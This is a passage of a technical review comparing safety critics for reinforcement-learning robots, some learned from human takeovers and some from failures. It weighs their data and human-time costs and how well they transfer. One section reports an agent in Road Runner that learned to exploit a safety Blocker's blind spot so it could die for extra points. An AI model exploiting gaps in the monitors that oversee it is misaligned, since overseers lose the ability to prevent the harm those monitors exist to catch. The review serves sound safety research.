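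A designer can also cause false alarms, independently of the supervisor, by setting a low threshold to avoid misses, as with the Blocker.

How people decide when to take over therefore matters, and Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Q-OIL*. Eight people with experience controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function to measure how close the robot was to finishing.

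The quality of the robot's latest action differed little between moments when people took over and moments when they didn't. Its recent progress differed more, because people tended to step in after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started getting further away. The researchers then tested how well simple rules predicted takeovers in data they had held back.

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were correct | Takeovers predicted |
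|---|---|---|
| Random, at the average human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The latest action was poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress had stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule did best, but more than 80% of its predictions were wrong. The study's instructions may also have contributed to the pattern, since, according to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow.

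A supervisor may well take over when a robot arm stalls, for example by hovering over a block without picking it up, even though nothing is about to break. A takeover critic trained on such cases would give hovering a high value. A recovery policy that then moved the arm to a state where takeovers are less common might get it working again, but a safety gate is meant to solve a different problem.

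Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared each person's action with the one the robot would have taken. According to the reference value function, the person's action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Overall, 30.1 per cent of stretches of human control moved the robot further from its goal.

Some of these 30 to 48 per cent of takeovers may still have been necessary, because the comparison assumes that a very good policy acts from the next step on. The robot's own policy might have followed a reasonable action with several bad ones, and the person may have been right to stop it. The study also measured progress on a task, not the risk of damage. To count unnecessary takeovers, Teegavarapu and colleagues would have had to let the robot continue from the same moments without help.

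### People miss what they cannot see

HIRL's perfect record in two Atari games gives some support to the claim that supervisors seldom miss a danger, though the catastrophes in those games were easy to recognise. Driving was harder, and HACO's car still had some collisions with a person at the wheel.

A low miss rate is reassuring only if the misses are spread evenly. In the example above, the supervisor misses 25 of the 500 dangerous moments, or 5 per cent. If the misses are random, the critic gives every dangerous moment a value of 0.95 and the misses do almost no harm. But if all 25 come from a loose wheel that the supervisor can't see, the critic learns that a loose wheel never leads to a takeover.

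Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when a robot learned to insert a USB plug. RLIF, which learns from takeovers, did poorly on this task. They think this was probably because the operator intervened late or inaccurately, partly due to a blocked view. They did not test this explanation separately.

The next table combines the loose wheel with the nervous supervisor in the corridor. It assumes that both critics learned from the same supervised runs, learned their labels perfectly, and judge only the present moment.

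| Kind of moment | Number | Risk without help | Takeover critic | Failure critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger the supervisor can see | 475 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Danger from the loose wheel | 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless corridor | 3,980 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 95,520 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The takeover critic is correct about dangers that people notice, too cautious about places that make them nervous, and far too optimistic about dangers they do not notice. Lowering the threshold cannot fix this last error, because the critic gives the loose wheel the same value as an ordinary safe moment. More hours with the same supervisors won't help either, since they will keep missing the same danger.

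The failure critic makes the opposite mistakes, because censoring removes the failures people can see coming and leaves those caused by the loose wheel. If nobody had supervised the robot, the failure critic would have been right in every row, but the robot would have failed 500 times instead of 25.

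## How much data and human time each critic needs

The supervisor in the last example prevented 475 failures, but she had to watch all 100,000 moments to do it. To compare the two critics fairly, a designer has to count the agent's steps, its failures, and the hours people spend watching, correcting and cleaning up.

Papers on reinforcement learning often use "sample efficiency" to cover both data and human time, though the term usually means only that an agent needs few steps. HACO's car, for example, needed far fewer steps than an ordinary learner, but a person had to sit at the wheel throughout. Li and colleagues, who built HACO, say that frequent demands can exhaust a person and lead to wrong or late corrections. More human time can therefore make the labels worse.

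### Failures for a failure critic

For Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these offline sets before the agent began its task:

| Task | Transitions | Transitions with a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze seen through images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
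| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

Failures are this common because the researchers staged them. There may be fewer separate accidents than failure transitions, since an arm that stays pressed against an obstacle could account for several transitions.

The critic may not have needed this much data. In Object Extraction, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 offline transitions and became much worse only with fewer. The smaller set contained about 18 failures, if they made up the same share as in the full set. But this result comes from one simulated task, and the critic also learned from later failures during the task. The offline data also trained the recovery policy, so the test does not show how much the critic alone needed.

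In this task, skipping the offline training did far more harm than stopping the later updates, so a designer who can allow only a few failures should probably stage them before the task begins.

Without staging, failures can be much rarer. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) uses a failure critic to help decide which robots in a fleet should get a human supervisor's attention. The researchers collected the critic's training data by running a policy that imitated demonstrations and recording the failures. They got 376 failures in 19,625 transitions with a simulated humanoid, 63 in 19,938 with a four-legged robot and 47 in 19,954 with a robot hand. At the hand's rate, collecting the 363 failures in the Object Extraction set would take about 154,000 transitions. Staging reduces the number of steps needed, but the robot still has to go through the failures.

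A failure critic needs little human time if a sensor can detect failures and a simple controller can cause them. Someone still has to write the controller and clean up after each failure.

### Hours for a takeover critic

A takeover critic needs someone to watch the safe moments as well as the dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time for HIRL, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions, with this formula:

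watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. The total human time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that made such attempts this rarely, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or nearly a year of eight-hour days. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the work would take two weeks of continuous watching.

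A failure critic also needs more agent steps when failures are rare, but nobody has to watch those steps. Suppose each critic needs 120 examples, a sensor detects every failure, and cleaning up after each failure takes two minutes. Suppose also that the supervisor spends 0.8 seconds on each step, misses nothing and never takes over unnecessarily.

| | One error in 166 steps | One error in 100,000 steps |
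|---|---|---|
| Agent steps, either critic | about 20,000 | 12 million |
| Failures, failure critic | 120 | 120 |
| Human hours, failure critic | 4 | 4 |
| Failures, takeover critic | 0 | 0 |
| Human hours, takeover critic | 4.4 | about 2,670 |

With the clumsy agent, the two critics take almost the same amount of human time, so it makes sense to use takeovers if failures do any real damage. With the careful agent, preventing each failure takes about 22 hours of watching. That may be worthwhile to keep a car from hitting someone, but not to keep a block from toppling.

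Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the time a supervisor spends watching the agent. One is to have the agent seek out catastrophes while the supervisor is there to block them. If it attempted one every ten observations, collecting 120 examples would take 16 minutes. This does no damage as long as the supervisor blocks every attempt, whereas a failure critic can learn from such an agent only if the failures happen.

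Another suggestion is to call the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. If that happened one per cent of the time, the 2,670 hours would fall to about 27. But Saunders and colleagues point out that the program deciding when to call must never miss a new catastrophe. The designer would therefore need a reliable warning system before the takeover critic had learned anything. A failure critic could help, much as one does in *Fleet-DAgger*, but only with dangers it can already detect.

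Checking the labels can also save time. An early Blocker for Road Runner let through about 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it without any further watching. The rate fell to 0.0001, a factor of about 20.

### Both kinds of label run out

As an agent improves, it provides fewer examples of danger for either critic. Kahn and colleagues recorded a disengagement about every nine metres while collecting LaND's data, or about 320 an hour. The trained robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. At the same speed, that would give only about 33 an hour, so collecting the same number again would take about 58 hours instead of six. The comparison is rough because the routes differed and some of the original data came from the weaker methods that LaND outperformed.

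As a robot improves, takeovers may become rare more slowly than failures because they happen earlier. In the earlier example, with the supervisor at the last position before the ledge, 800 runs from three steps away gave about 180 takeovers, or about 100 falls if nobody was supervising. If the robot learns to go forward only one time in ten instead of half the time, the same number of runs gives about seven takeovers, or about one fall without supervision. Takeovers become 25 times rarer and falls 125 times rarer, because a fall requires one more mistake.

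Saunders and colleagues note that an agent that learns quickly may increase the human time needed, because it soon stops attempting catastrophes and leaves the Blocker with few examples to learn from.

The agent itself may also forget what it has learned about danger. Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker's protection and counted how often it still tried to enter the forbidden zone. They ran it with learning on and off, and in each case it either sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one. The table gives the attempted catastrophes per episode.

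| | Random choice | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

Random choice alone cannot explain the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, because during learning they were more frequent when it always took the most probable action. When learning was turned off, the attempts became rarer or stopped. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent forgot the danger as it learned from new experience, and had to attempt the catastrophe again to relearn it. During learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

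The test concerns the agent's policy, but a critic that keeps learning mainly from recent, safe experience could forget in the same way. HIRL avoids this by leaving the Blocker unchanged once it takes over from the person. Recovery RL keeps the offline failures in the critic's data. LaND draws half of each training batch from sequences that end in a disengagement, so its network keeps training on dangerous examples even when they are a small part of the data.

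This rebalancing makes each disengagement count for more, but it also raises the critic's estimates. If one sequence in twenty normally ends in a disengagement and the program raises that share to half, a situation with a true risk of 5 per cent gets an estimate of 50 per cent. LaND can tolerate this because it only compares plans. The designer of a gate with a fixed risk threshold would have to correct the estimates.

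### What one takeover can teach

The number of examples a critic needs also depends on how much it learns from each one. If warnings spread back through the recursion by one step per run, the robot has to fall three times before the warning reaches the point three steps from the ledge. If a supervisor takes over two steps from the ledge, the warning reaches that point after a single run. But the critic then learns to predict takeovers rather than falls, and many of the runs the supervisor interrupts would not have ended in a fall.

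If the program records what the person does during a takeover, the agent can also learn what to do instead, whereas a recorded crash shows only that something went wrong.

The supervisor's habits also affect how many labels she provides. One twenty-second takeover gives one label, while ten two-second takeovers give ten. Huang and colleagues had one participant try both styles in their driving simulator. Frequent, short takeovers produced a more successful agent than a few long ones, and its reward varied less during training. One participant is weak evidence, but the change is easy to try.

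Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several training examples from each takeover. Once a second, their program predicts where a simulated car will go if the agent repeats its current action for the next ten steps, and shows this path to the person. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over for those ten steps.

The program then assumes that the person would make the same correction at each of the first few states on the predicted path. Suppose the car is heading for a parked van and the person steers left. The program records a preference for "left" over "straight on" at several points closer to the van, so the agent can learn about these dangerous positions without visiting them.

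For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log π(person's action | s) − log π(agent's action | s)])

Here π is the policy's probability for an action, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The quantity falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the agent's. A second term trains the policy to imitate what the person did while driving.

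The number of predicted states, L, has to be a compromise. If L is too small, the comparisons do not reach the dangerous positions. If it is too large, the correction may no longer be right, because a driver who steers left for the van has to straighten up after passing it. Cai and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the policies, that the agent's shortfall compared with the person is at most a constant times

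√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the agent visits, δ_pref measures how much the recorded preferences differ from the person's actual preferences there, and ε is the remaining training error. Increasing L lowers δ_dist but raises δ_pref. L = 4 worked best in the driving tests.

The table compares the method with three others after 10,000 training steps with a real person. In Thrifty-DAgger, the program determines when to request help, while PVP learns a value function from takeovers.

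| Method | Steps driven by the person | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |

The new method did best with the least human driving, and the whole experiment took 12 minutes. But the 2,900 steps do not include those that the agent drove, which the person also had to watch. HACO's low score is partly due to the small budget, since its own researchers reported 83 per cent after 30,000 steps.

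In further tests with an artificial driver in place of the person, the full method succeeded in 81 per cent of test drives, compared with 42 per cent when it only imitated the driver's actions, so the comparisons account for much of the gain. The method still succeeded in 78 per cent of drives when its predictions came from a simple model that assumed all other traffic was standing still, so the predictions did not need to be very accurate.

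All the tests were in simulation, and the method assumes the person always knows the best correction. It trains a policy and has no safety critic. A takeover critic could perhaps use the predicted states as additional warnings, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

### Collisions or disengagements on the same robot

*BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) describes the LaND researchers' earlier navigation system, which learned from collisions. Both systems used the same model of wheeled robot and worked in much the same way, with a network that uses a camera image to predict the results of a planned series of movements.

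The BADGR robot collected data by driving under a random policy that changed its speed and direction gradually. In towns, a laser scanner recorded a collision when an obstacle was close. The scanner also registered tall grass as an obstacle, so off-road the robot used a motion sensor that detected when it was stuck. After a collision, the robot backed up, turned and carried on. A person had to reset it when it flipped over or got into other trouble it could not escape.

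| | LaND | BADGR |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent collecting data | 6 hours | 42 hours |
| Data points | 34,800, one every half metre | up to about 600,000, four a second |
| Source of the danger label | Person with a remote control | Laser scanner or motion sensor |
| Person's part | Followed the robot and put it back on the sidewalk | Monitored it remotely and reset it when necessary |

LaND used a seventh of BADGR's robot time, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more informative disengagements are, because the two systems had different tasks. LaND had to stay on sidewalks, while BADGR drove in towns and off-road and also learned to prefer smooth ground. BADGR also collected its data with a random policy, which was probably less efficient at finding useful examples than the trained policies LaND used. BADGR might also have needed less than the 42 hours of data the researchers collected.

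The human time is also hard to compare. Someone followed LaND's robot for all six hours and intervened about every 11 seconds. BADGR's robot could recover from most collisions by itself. Its 42 hours could have taken more of a person's time than LaND's six if someone monitored it remotely throughout, but much less if they only had to respond to occasional alerts.

The labels also cover different dangers. Kahn and colleagues state that BADGR can learn only about events that its sensors can measure and that its designers are willing to let happen. Driving onto a flat, empty street causes no collision, so BADGR's collision label would not mark it as dangerous, but the person following LaND's robot disengaged it for doing this. BADGR's collision label doesn't always require a failure, though. In towns, the scanner triggered the label when an obstacle was near, partly to avoid damaging property,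 and so gave an early warning without a human supervisor.

Kahn and colleagues argue that LaND's data cost nothing extra because companies already pay people to supervise robots during testing. This is a good reason to use existing disengagement records, but it does not apply to a company that would have to hire supervisors just to train a critic. Kahn and colleagues also call constant monitoring "tedious and costly".

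### No direct comparison

A direct test would train both critics on the same task with the same number of agent steps and count failures and human hours separately. A limited search of preprints found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere.

The closest comparison is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), which tests an automatic intervention rule against several other methods, including the conservative failure critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. One simulated task was to follow a circle at high speed without leaving a narrower safe area, and the other was to run fast while keeping one part of the body within a height range. The rule greatly reduced failures during training, and the agent still earned high rewards afterwards. But the rule used the distance to the unsafe region, no person took part, and the study did not train a critic on takeovers.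 The study therefore shows that well-designed interventions can work, but not how much human time labeling would take.

*Interactive Learning on Safe Navigation in Cluster Dynamic Environments* (Chen, Chen and Yang, 2022), an unreviewed student report, compares human interventions with a mathematical safety controller. A simulated robot had to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles. After 200 training episodes, it succeeded in all 30 test runs with the controller, in 10 per cent after training on human interventions and in 17 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither safety method used a learned critic, and the controller relied on knowledge of how the robot moved. Chen and colleagues suspect that the human interventions hindered the robot's learning because the person could see the whole area, while the robot could detect only the three nearest obstacles. When they limited the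 robot to detecting one obstacle, it succeeded in five of ten runs after training on interventions, only two more than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

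## Whether the critic still works for a new agent, task or supervisor

Staged failures and long hours of watching are easier to justify if the designer can reuse the critic they produce. Four things can change between training a critic and reusing it:

- **the agent**, if the designer replaces it or it learns a new policy
- **the task**, for example if a walking robot has to go faster
- **the setting**, through new objects, a slippery floor or a moved camera
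- **the supervisor**, if another person starts watching the robot

### What has to stay the same

A new agent, task or supervisor can change the correct value from the one the critic learned. In the ledge example, if a reckless robot replaces the half-and-half robot, a critic that was exact for the half-and-half robot gives only half the correct value two steps out.

A critic can also fail when the correct value stays the same but the input is unlike anything in its training data. For example, moving the camera to the other side of the ledge changes the image but not the danger. A program may be able to detect that an image is unfamiliar, but it cannot detect from a familiar image that the robot has become reckless.

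| What changes | What a failure critic needs | What a takeover critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The new policy is about as risky after each action | The same, and the supervisor trusts the new agent about as much |
| Task | The same events count as failures, and the robot stays in familiar situations | The same reasons for taking over, and familiar situations |
| Setting | Actions have the same effects, and the sensor readings look familiar | The same, and the supervisor can see the same dangers |
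| Supervisor | Nothing, if nobody rescued the robot in the training data | The new person takes over at about the same moments |

### Other agents

HIRL's Blocker, which imitates a person's decisions to block single actions, should transfer easily to another agent. Each label concerns only the present action, so it doesn't depend on which agent acts next. If a Pong paddle is just above the forbidden zone and moves down, it enters the zone whichever agent controls it.

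Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong Blocker while a person watched an agent that learned with A3C, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then used the Blocker with A3C agents with different network designs and settings, and with an agent that used another algorithm, Double DQN. They also tried an A3C agent previously trained on a version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

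The catastrophe-seeking agent was perhaps an easier test than it sounds. It had learned to head for the zone, which is different from learning to get past the Blocker. Its paddle also moves only up and down, so it has few ways to enter the zone.

In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by exploiting the Blocker's mistakes. If it died at the right moment on the first level, it could repeat part of that level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate was almost as high as that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it.

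Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because that position looked unlike the others it had seen. They describe the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs that the Blocker gets wrong. When the Blocker misses a death that earns points, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, even without a plan to deceive the Blocker. The agent's own learning had taken it outside the Blocker's training data, much as replacing the agent might have done.

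The 20 minutes of label correction described earlier cut the death rate to 0.0001 per frame without new frames, which suggests that wrong labels caused at least some of the deaths. Even at the lower rate, the agent would die about 1,600 times in another 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for more oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, which would take more human time.

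A critic that predicts further ahead is harder to reuse, because its correct values depend on the policy that acts next. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that SQRL's mask, which removes actions above the risk threshold, also protects a policy trained separately from the critic. Under their assumptions, the critic flags any step that could lead directly to a failure. But one of those assumptions excludes small risks, which can add up.

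Suppose the ground along the ledge is slippery, and each step there has a 5 per cent chance of causing a fall. The old policy takes one such step and then leaves, so with a discount of 0.8 the critic gives the step a value of 0.04. A new policy walks along the edge for 20 steps. The critic still gives each step a value of 0.04, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so it allows them all, but the chance of a fall at some point is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. To correct the estimate, the critic would have to learn from the new agent's runs, including some of its falls.

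Newer failure monitors have had some encouraging results with agents they were not trained on. *ReAP* (2026) tested a monitor, without retraining it, on robot policies other than the one it had learned from. Its performance fell but stayed fairly close to the original level. *ActProbe* (2026), which looks for early signs of failure in a robot's actions, reports that these signs also carry over to other policies without retraining. But these tests do not reproduce the pressure on the Blocker in Road Runner, where the agent kept learning and earned points whenever it got past the Blocker.

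### Other tasks

What counts as a failure often doesn't depend on the agent's goal. A walking robot that falls has failed whether it was going to the door or the window, so a critic that has learned what leads to falls might be useful for both tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL for this kind of reuse and tested it on harder versions of tasks the agent had already practised.

| Simulated robot | Practice | New condition | Failure |
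|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Walk at 0.3 metres per second | Walk at 0.4 metres per second | Falling over |
| Four-legged robot | Walk with normal foot friction | 25 per cent more foot friction | Falling over |
| Five-fingered hand | Turn a cube by a quarter turn | Turn it by a further eighth | Dropping the cube |

In a separate navigation task, the agent could reach the goal either by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer, safer route around them. Random noise in its movements made the bridge risky.

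The experiments compared SQRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary learning method without a safety critic, and with four earlier safe methods. One optimised performance in the worst cases, one estimated reward cautiously using a group of critics, and one penalised broken constraints. The fourth started from the policy SQRL had learned in practice and subtracted the safety critic's risk estimate from the reward. Every method went through the same two stages, practice and then further learning.

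In the navigation task, SQRL fell in about 1 per cent of cases while learning. The four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL as it learned to walk faster, and about three times as often with SAC. With the robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube less often than the other methods, but its policy could be too cautious, and SAC was better at turning the cube. The paper gives total failures only as curves.

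These results are good evidence that a failure critic can help with a somewhat harder version of a familiar task. They are weaker evidence that it can help with a really different task, since the robot kept the same body, the failures were of the same kind, and the faster walk was only a third faster. The figures also leave out the falls during practice.

The designer also has to carry over the risk threshold and the discount. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both during practice, because tuning them on the harder task would have caused more failures there. But the right settings may change with the task. For example, with SQRL's default settings, an inevitable fall triggers the alarm six steps ahead, and a robot that moves a third faster covers a third more ground in those six steps.

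The SQRL tests included no comparison with a new critic trained from scratch on the harder task, so they do not show how much the old critic's experience helped. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) made that comparison for a critic that estimates task success. A critic trained on 64 tasks started well ahead of a new one with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar scenes. The gap closed after one more round of learning, and the old critic then fell behind. The researchers suggest that the old critic may have lost some of its ability to learn, but they did not test this.

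An old safety critic could be worth reusing for a new agent, task or supervisor. It is most useful at the beginning, when a new critic would have no failures to learn from. The designer could start with the old critic and replace it once the new one had enough data.

There may also be a more basic obstacle to carrying safety over to new tasks. Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the link between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complicated than the link between a task and any way of doing it. For example, a drone can reach any goal in an empty room by flying straight at it, but in a cluttered room the safe route also depends on the objects in the way. In their simulated drone tests, a neural network imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on its training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder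 to imitate on new tasks.

Their result concerns agents that must plan a whole safe course of action from a task description. A safety critic's task is easier because it only rates the next action and doesn't need the goal as an input. This is a good argument for keeping the critic separate from the task policy. Separation doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because a new goal changes the agent's actions and may lead it into situations missing from the critic's training data.

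Failure monitors have had mixed results on new tasks. *ActProbe* trained its monitor on pick-and-place tasks and tested it on unseen tasks from five categories, including opening doors and turning appliances on. The monitor averaged 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *ReAP* reports only a modest lead over the strongest other monitors on unseen tasks, and suggests that its monitor still depends partly on how particular tasks look.

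A takeover critic can mislead on a new task because the behavior that led people to take over may be correct there. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls, so a critic trained while a robot arm picked up cans may predict a takeover when the arm hovers over one. If the new task is to inspect the cans with a camera on the arm, the arm should hover. A failure critic trained on toppled cans would not have this problem.

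### Unfamiliar settings

A critic could be more useful in a new setting if it also estimated its own uncertainty. In *SEVI*, a failure critic for robot arms estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty for each action the task policy proposes. The recovery policy takes control if either is too high.

The critic learns from the usual recursion, but its network outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The program converts them into the two estimates:

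risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

uncertainty = β / (ν × (α − 1))

The first formula turns m into a value between 0 and 1. In the second, ν measures how much evidence supports the estimate, while α and β describe how widely the training targets vary. If α is 3 and β is 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 when ν is 10 and 0.5 when ν is 1. For plugging in a USB connector, the limits were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. An action with an estimated risk of 0.2 would therefore go ahead when ν is 10, but the recovery policy would take over when ν is 1.

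A network could make itself look certain by always giving a high value for ν. To discourage this, the training includes a penalty for claiming strong evidence when the estimate is far from its target:

|target − m| × (2ν + α)

Here the program first converts the target to the same scale as m. The researchers checked the result by training critics on 20, 100 or 200 runs from one place where the robot tended to get stuck. On 50 further runs from that place, the uncertainty was lower for critics trained on more runs.

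They then tested the critic in changed settings. In Block Plucking, where a simulated arm removes the middle block from a stack of three, they moved the cameras and shifted the stack. In Transport Nut, they shifted a nut and the peg it had to fit. In the USB task, on a real arm, they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary critic in the table has the same kind of risk target as SQRL's critic and does not estimate uncertainty.

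| Task | Ordinary critic, familiar setting | Ordinary critic, changed setting | SEVI, familiar setting | SEVI, changed setting | Unsafe runs SEVI caught, changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 73% |
| Transport Nut | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 48% |
| USB insertion | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 57% |

SEVI was more accurate throughout, but it still missed 43 per cent of the unsafe USB runs in the changed setting. Its score there was respectable mainly because it raised no alarm in 91 per cent of the safe runs. The share of unsafe runs caught is more useful to a designer who cares most about failures, and on that measure SEVI beat the ordinary critic by only six percentage points.

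The table also gives limited support to the idea that SEVI handles change especially well. Its accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points in every task when the setting changed. Its lead over the ordinary critic grew from 8 to 14 points in Block Plucking, but only from 14 to 16 in the USB task, and it shrank from 23 to 16 in Transport Nut. Estimating uncertainty seems to have helped in familiar settings too.

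SEVI's advantage appears to come from its uncertainty estimate. Without that estimate, SEVI scored 0.66, 0.46 and 0.59 in the three changed settings, about the same as the ordinary critic. A group of five separately trained critics, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty, scored 0.74, 0.59 and 0.64. On the real robot, the group took about three times as long as SEVI to evaluate an action.

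In a separate test, the real arm learned the USB task in three three-hour sessions for each method. The average number of unsafe events per session fell from 35 with the ordinary critic to 15 with SEVI, and the final success rate rose from 68 to 83 per cent. Without the uncertainty estimate, there were 32 unsafe events. The arm learned in the normal setting, so the test shows that SEVI can make training safer, but not that this holds after the setting changes.

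The researchers compared SEVI with their own versions of other methods. Their version of SQRL used SEVI's recovery policy, whereas the original SQRL has none. Sharing the recovery policy was a sensible way to compare the critics, but the result does not show how SEVI compares with the original SQRL.

Uncertainty helps only if the change shows up in the critic's inputs. If a floor becomes slippery but looks the same, the critic may still give its old estimate with high confidence. It would then have to learn from new slips, or have been trained on floors with different amounts of grip. Srinivasan and colleagues tried this kind of varied training in simulation, changing the four-legged robot's foot friction and the mass of its body and legs, and report that the robot could still learn safely.

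The critic's inputs may also matter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared a critic that takes both the state and the action with one that takes only the state. The state-only critic relies on a fixed model of how the robot moves to predict where an action will lead. When the researchers disturbed the robot or changed its surroundings, that model became inaccurate and the critic that took both inputs did better.

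### Another supervisor

If nobody rescued the robot in the training data, a failure critic doesn't depend on a supervisor, but it still depends on the designer's definition of failure. In Recovery RL's block tasks, for example, a failure meant that a block had tilted by at least 15 degrees. A new owner who wanted a limit of 10 degrees could relabel the old runs and retrain the critic, provided the log included the angles. A limit of 20 degrees would be harder to apply because the episodes ended at 15.

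A critic trained on takeovers learns the habits of the supervisor who made them. The log does not show when a new supervisor would have taken over, so that person would have to watch the recordings and mark those moments.

For the half-and-half robot three steps from the ledge, the value of "forward" was 0.8 with a supervisor who took over two steps from the edge, and 0.32 with one who waited until the last position. If the second supervisor replaces the first and the critic isn't updated, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 will keep blocking a move that the new supervisor would allow.

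The label also depends on how much the supervisor trusts the agent. Suppose the same supervisor takes over from the reckless robot two steps from the ledge, because she has seen it fall, but lets the half-and-half robot reach the last position. The correct values are again 0.8 for the reckless robot and 0.32 for the half-and-half robot. If she had waited until the last position with both, the reckless robot's value would have been 0.64 and the other's would still have been 0.32. Replacing the agent can therefore change a takeover critic's correct values both because the new robot behaves differently and because the supervisor responds to it differently.

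People quickly form expectations about a robot's abilities, and researchers sometimes encourage them to. In a study for *MILE* (2025), which models when and how people intervene, 10 participants first watched three runs to learn what the robot could do. The researchers didn't tell them how often to take over, so they had to decide for themselves how much to trust the robot.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) measured how supervisors differ when they watch the same robot. The study showed 27 people (11 novices, 11 with moderate experience and 5 experienced) the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per recording by giving the robot a new point to drive to.

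Novices intervened significantly earlier than the two more experienced groups, often because the robot had stopped or was close to an obstacle. The more experienced groups gave it longer to recover by itself. In simulations of what happened next, the robot explored more of the tunnels after interventions by the more experienced groups than it did alone, but there was no significant difference after interventions by novices. A critic trained on these novices' takeovers would therefore often call for help that did little to improve the robot's exploration.

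The robot's problem in this study was getting stuck, so intervening early did little harm, but near a ledge the novices' caution might have been useful. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. This probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. The choice of tunnel also explained more of the variation in timing than experience did.

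People can intervene more as they gain experience with an agent. In Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in around 9 per cent. New users were more likely to approve each action before the agent took it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work for longer but stepping in when something seems unusual. A critic trained on new users' interruptions would predict too few interruptions by experienced users. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder work, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

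Supervisors also differ in how fast they react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers taking control from automated cars, cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Differences in cars and roads may account for some of this range, but the review also finds large differences between drivers, and older drivers usually take longer.

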